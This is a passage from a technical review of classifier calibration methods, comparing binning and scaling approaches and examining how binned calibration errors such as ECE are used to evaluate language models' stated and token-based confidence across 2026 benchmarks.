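With more classes, structured matrix scaling performs best, followed by structured vector scaling and plain vector scaling. Matrix scaling recomputes each class's log score from the log scores of all K classes, which takes K(K + 1) parameters and easily overfits. In the 2017 tests, it raised the ECE of one CIFAR-100 network from 16.5 to 25.5 percent. The structured version penalises these parameters by an amount that depends on the number of cases and classes. ImageNet has too many classes for structured matrix scaling. The best method there was ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled scores with the original ones and with equal probabilities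 for all classes.

Quadratic scaling and the two structured methods come from earlier work by Berta and colleagues, which is a reason for some caution about these methods' exact rank. This hardly affects the conclusion about binning, because beta calibration and Platt scaling, which are older methods by other researchers, did about as well with two classes.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smoothness is what matters. Their cleanest evidence comes from centred isotonic regression, which joins the steps of ordinary isotonic regression with sloping lines. It had a better average Brier score than the ordinary version on five of the seven benchmarks, including all four tabular ones. The ordinary version did better on the other two, which both use images. Smoothness seems to help, but the gaps are too small for it to account for the whole difference between binning and scaling.

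Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, from January 2026, compared five methods on two-class tabular tasks, including Platt scaling, isotonic regression, Beta calibration and Venn-Abers prediction. It did not test histogram binning or BBQ. Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the new case were negative and once as if it were positive, and combines the results. It lowered the log loss in 63 percent of cases, by 14.2 percent on average. Beta calibration lowered it in 67 percent of cases, by 13.7 percent on average. Platt scaling helped in only half the cases.

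In CalArena, Venn-Abers barely improved the tabular predictions. Manokhin and Grønhaug's results may differ because they included weak models such as naive Bayes, which leave more to correct. For the strongest models in their study, such as CatBoost and TabICL, recalibration seldom lowered the log loss. This may be partly because they took the calibration cases out of the training data, so the recalibrated models had learned from fewer cases. A developer with little data faces the same trade-off, and it is often reasonable not to recalibrate a strong tabular model.

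### Why other studies favour binning

Several studies found that binning beats temperature scaling. Gupta and Ramdas reported this for class-wise and top-label calibration on CIFAR data, and Patel and colleagues reported it for their I-Max bins on ImageNet. In *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), histogram binning gave the best confidence calibration for almost all the CIFAR-10 networks.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing results on different measures. CalArena also ranks the binning methods best by ECE on two-class tabular tasks, so the studies agree on that point. In *Calibration of Neural Networks*, temperature scaling and vector scaling had the best log loss. Unlike the Brier score, ECE ignores lost refinement, which favours binning, and misses errors inside bins, which can favour scaling.

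How binning is extended to many classes also matters. CalArena did not test bins shared by all classes, top-label binning or I-Max, so its ImageNet result is strong evidence against separate equal-mass bins for each class, but not against binning in general. In Patel and colleagues' tests, shared I-Max bins lowered the log loss on ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the choice of extension can't fully explain why binning trailed in CalArena, because it also trailed on two-class tasks, which need no extension.

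The studies also have different aims. CalArena scores the whole probability vector. A developer who shows users only the predicted class and its confidence can bin just the confidence, which leaves the accuracy unchanged. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings could change for this narrower goal.

### Guarantees, and the limits of the benchmark

Defenders of binning also point to an advantage that the Brier score doesn't measure. Kumar and colleagues argue that users can measure histogram binning's calibration error but not a scaling method's. With enough data, binning's calibration guarantee also holds for any classifier. A hospital that has to state how far its risk estimates could be off may reasonably accept slightly worse predictions in exchange.

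With two classes, binning makes predictions only a little worse. Even equal-mass binning raised the average Brier score on the tabular tasks by less than 0.005. With hundreds of classes and separate bins for each, the loss in prediction quality is too large to accept. The argument that binning makes calibration error easier to measure also doesn't extend to BBQ. Patel and colleagues note that BBQ's weighted average produces nearly continuous outputs, so its calibration error is as hard to measure as that of a scaling method.

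CalArena may be somewhat unfair to histogram binning because it ran every method with fixed settings. Histogram binning always started with ten bins, although the best number grows with the size of the calibration set. Tuning would probably close only part of the gap between histogram binning and the scaling methods, since BBQ adapts its bins to the data and still performs worse than those methods.

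Berta and colleagues list other limits. They fitted every method to probabilities instead of logits, though a check on the image models suggests this made no difference to their conclusions. The image benchmarks are small, and several recent methods were left out because they were too slow or had no usable code. CalArena also contains no language models. When a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), there are so many classes that only a few of these methods could be applied.

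## How are binned calibration errors used for language models?

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, but its users mostly want to know whether the whole answer is right. Evaluators therefore treat each answer as a two-class case, right or wrong, and compare one confidence per answer with the frequency of right answers. ECE then works as it does for any classifier, but two of its weaknesses matter more. Language models tend to output the same few round numbers as confidences, and these often lie exactly on the edges of the bins. A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

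### Right or wrong, and how confident

Standard calibration measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The label is easy to get for multiple-choice questions, code that can be checked with tests, and mathematics problems with a known final answer. For free text, human graders or a second language model compare the answer with a reference, and their mistakes produce wrong labels that distort the ECE.

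The confidence usually comes from one of three sources:

- Token probabilities: the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and often takes a root to adjust for length. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36, or 0.6 after the adjustment. A model that is sure of a fact but could phrase it in many ways gets a low value.
- A stated percentage: the prompt asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works even if the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities.
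- Agreement between samples: the model answers the same question several times, and the evaluator groups the answers by meaning. If 12 of 16 answers agree, their confidence is 0.75.

The ECE then measures confidence calibration, pooled over all questions. The 2015 and 2017 formulas agree here because the event being predicted is already "the answer is right". Top-label and class-wise calibration have no obvious counterpart, since free-text answers rarely repeat and the letters A to D mean something different in every question.

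A long answer can be partly right. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each answer into short claims, each with its own confidence. On trivia questions, this gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.006, against 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole answers. On questions built around common misconceptions, it did much worse than temperature scaling (0.412 against 0.118) because GPT-4o was confident about false claims.

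### Stated confidences cluster on round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

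Such clusters make the edges of the bins important. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and states only two confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 87 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 lies exactly on an edge, and most papers never specify which bin includes the edge. If 0.90 belongs to the top bin, that bin holds all 200 answers, with a mean confidence of 0.945 and an accuracy of 0.925, and the ECE is 0.02. If it belongs to the bin below, the two gaps between confidence and accuracy are counted separately, and the ECE is 0.10, five times as large.

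*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins, plus an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1. The paper's formula puts a confidence of 0.90 in the lower of the two neighboring bins, but the caption of its calibration plots puts it in the upper one. For the 200 answers above, the calibration error would be 0.10 under the formula and 0.02 under the caption.

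With so few distinct values, no bins are needed. Grouping the answers by stated confidence gives 0.10 under any convention, and errors at different confidences can't cancel. The frequencies for rare values are noisy, but those values have little weight.

Equal-mass bins don't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 41 percent of Dai and Wang's general-knowledge questions, so ten equal-mass bins must spread these identical confidences over at least five bins, and the order in which the software sorts ties decides which answers go where. On the same questions, its ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. (Dai and Wang's text puts the change from ten to twenty bins at up to about 13 percent, but these figures differ by 24 percent.)

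When the binning changes, the ranking of methods by ECE can be more stable than the ECE values. Dai and Wang found that asking for a confidence from 0 to 20 gave a lower ECE than asking for 0 to 100, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the confidence of AI agents, reports that its method had the lowest or tied-lowest ECE with 5 to 20 bins of either kind, except in one case, where it trailed by 0.01. A clear lead within one study therefore probably doesn't depend on the binning, but ECEs from different studies are hard to compare.

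### Results from 2026

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, published a test of stated confidence in 15 models. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known texts, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a given day. Each model answered all the questions three times. The main measure is the Brier score, with ECE in ten equal-width bins alongside it. These are some of the results:

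| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.760 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.827 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 0.705 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 0.766 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.690 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 0.745 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.553 | 0.344 |

Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score. But the Brier score also depends on how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, and GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower ECE.

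The ECEs near the top of the table are too close to the noise level to rank the entries. A perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.10 could have an average ECE of up to about 0.056 on 200 questions in ten bins, and averaging three runs doesn't remove this bias. The volunteer's 0.053 may therefore be entirely noise. For the two leading models, the benchmark also reports smooth ECE, which needs no bins. It was 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a larger difference than between their ECEs.

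The benchmark replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25 percent confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 19 percent of the time, so its ECE of 0.083 probably makes it look better calibrated than it is.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time. In one set, LifeEval, the model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability, so the bin frequencies contain no sampling noise. The ECE ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34 percent on average, but the true probability was under 10 percent.

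Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of confidence from token probabilities in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They used the sweep estimator, which adds bins as long as the frequencies keep rising from one bin to the next. They compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, 30 models in all. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a text predictor follow requests, significantly worsened calibration.

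Results on newer models come from *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level proof tasks in theoretical computer science. The models stated a confidence while writing each proof, and an external verifier then accepted or rejected the proof. *TCSAlgBench* reports the root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE.

| Model and setting | RMS calibration error (%) | Proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
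| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 10.8 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 19.1 | 10.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest calibration error, but only eight of its proofs passed. A model that stated 2 percent confidence for every proof would have an error at least as low. *TCSAlgBench* notes that the low error doesn't show that the model can identify the few proofs that pass.

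### Should every benchmark report calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and want peer reviewers to treat a missing score as a gap in the method. They looked at the public reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. If two models are both right 90 percent of the time, but only one gives low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, that one is more useful. This matters most for automated systems that act on a model's answers without a human check. Most benchmarks already label answers right or wrong, so the extra work is mainly asking for a confidence with each answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 hard questions, already does this, although Scale AI ranks the models on its leaderboard by accuracy.

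There are strong reasons to report something about a language model's confidence, but ECE alone is a poor choice. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, repeat the familiar objection that a model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. They also argue that a calibrated model is miscalibrated on the questions it gets wrong. This argument is weaker, because nobody can identify those questions in advance, and any confidence above zero would fail the same test.

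Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show that the problem occurs in practice. They compared sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that were right 28 percent of the time. The third source is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They computed ECE with ten bins. Resolution is one of the three terms that make up the Brier score, and higher resolution is better.

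| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three and agreement the worst, but their order by Brier score is the opposite. Agreement's worse calibration raises its Brier score by about 0.006, while its better resolution lowers it by 0.032, about five times as much. The stated confidences had a low ECE because they stayed close to the overall accuracy after recalibration.

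Without recalibration, a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 factual questions and measured calibration error with 20 equal-width bins. The model's stated confidences were nearly always close to 1, and their RMS calibration error was 0.778, compared with 0.251 for agreement between samples. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.83 for agreement.

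AUC can't replace ECE either. A model that gives 0.99 confidence for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one has a perfect AUC, but anyone who takes those numbers literally will trust all its mistakes. The Brier score is the best single measure because it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE and AUC can then show where the loss comes from.

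Calibration results depend on the prompt as well as the model, even when a full set of measures is reported. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats: a number, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When the model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it still chose to pass 27 percent of the time.

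### Histogram binning of a model's confidence

Histogram binning suits language models in that each commonly stated confidence value can have its own bin, so no resolution is lost. Binning then replaces a stated 100 with the frequency of right answers at 100, such as Gemini's 79 percent. It also works with scores that aren't probabilities, since it only needs to sort them. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) used equal-mass binning in this way on an uncertainty score for GPT-3.5-turbo, with half of each benchmark as the calibration set. The correction was effective, but it applies only to the benchmark that supplied the calibration cases.

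A single correction for all questions can also hide differences between topics. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.8, and is right 65 percent of the time on geography and 95 percent of the time on politics. If half the questions are on each topic, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, so histogram binning leaves its confidence at 0.8. But that confidence is off by 0.15 for any user who asks about only one of the topics.

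Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, therefore bin within groups of similar questions. A small language model turns each question and its answer into a vector, a tree-shaped partition divides the vectors into groups, and each group gets its own equal-mass histogram binning. A second version uses scaling-binning, with a sigmoid whose slope and offset vary by group but share information between groups. These are the results for an open model from Mistral on MMLU, a collection of exam questions:

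| Method | Calibration error within groups | Selective answering |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.639 | 0.255 |
| Histogram binning | 0.352 | 0.132 |
| Platt scaling | 0.258 | 0.126 |
| Binning within groups | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| Group-specific scaling, then binning | 0.149 | 0.306 |

The last column is the accuracy of the answers above a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, so higher is better. Both group methods have much lower errors than the others, but they are designed to lower this error measure. Only the version with scaling also improved selective answering for this model. The last column is hard to interpret because Platt scaling halves its value without changing the order of the answers, so high confidences apparently also raise it by themselves.

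The guarantee for histogram binning also applies to the groups, but the calibration data has to be divided among the bins in all the groups. Manggala and colleagues recommend about 400 cases per bin to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 5,000 calibration cases. That allows only 12 bins in total, or two for each of six topics.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) allows groups to overlap, so a question can count as both medical and long. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) explains that the groups come from clustering similar prompts. The algorithm rounds the confidences to a grid and finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the cases. It shifts those confidences by the gap, rounds them again and repeats the process. When it stops, each group's average squared gap, multiplied by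 the group's share of all cases, is at most a chosen limit α. With α = 0.1, this takes fewer than 400 iterations.
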